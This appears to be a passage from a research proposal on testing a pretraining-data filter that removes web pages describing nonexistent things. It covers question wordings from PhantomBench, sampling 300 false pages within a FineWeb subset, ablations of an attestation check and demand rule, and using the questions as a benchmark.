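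PhantomBench provides suitable wordings, such as "Is there anything called X?" and "When was X first introduced?" The researchers should ask each question in several versions, with live search switched off, both before and after post-training. If the difference between the sets disappears after post-training, the filter isn't needed for this purpose.

A test on 100 billion tokens would use 1/150 of FineWeb's 15 trillion, so a random sample would keep only about two of 300 pages about the same season. Since the number of false pages seems to matter more than their share, the researchers should keep all 300 and sample the rest of the corpus around them. The false pages would then be a larger share of the text than normal, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with more ordinary text to see whether the effect shrinks.

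Further pairs of models could test labelling the flagged pages, or adding text about what exists, instead of deleting pages. Another comparison should use the attestation check without the demand rule. In the worked example, the check alone would flag 18,000 false pages and 98,000 others, so the demand rule makes the filter far more precise. If the rule added little in practice, a developer could do without search data.

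The questions would also be useful as a benchmark. AutoData's agent looks for the selection rule that gives the trained model the best score, and developers who compare filters by hand do much the same. If the score depends only on questions about things that exist, neither has a reason to choose a filter that removes false claims that something exists.
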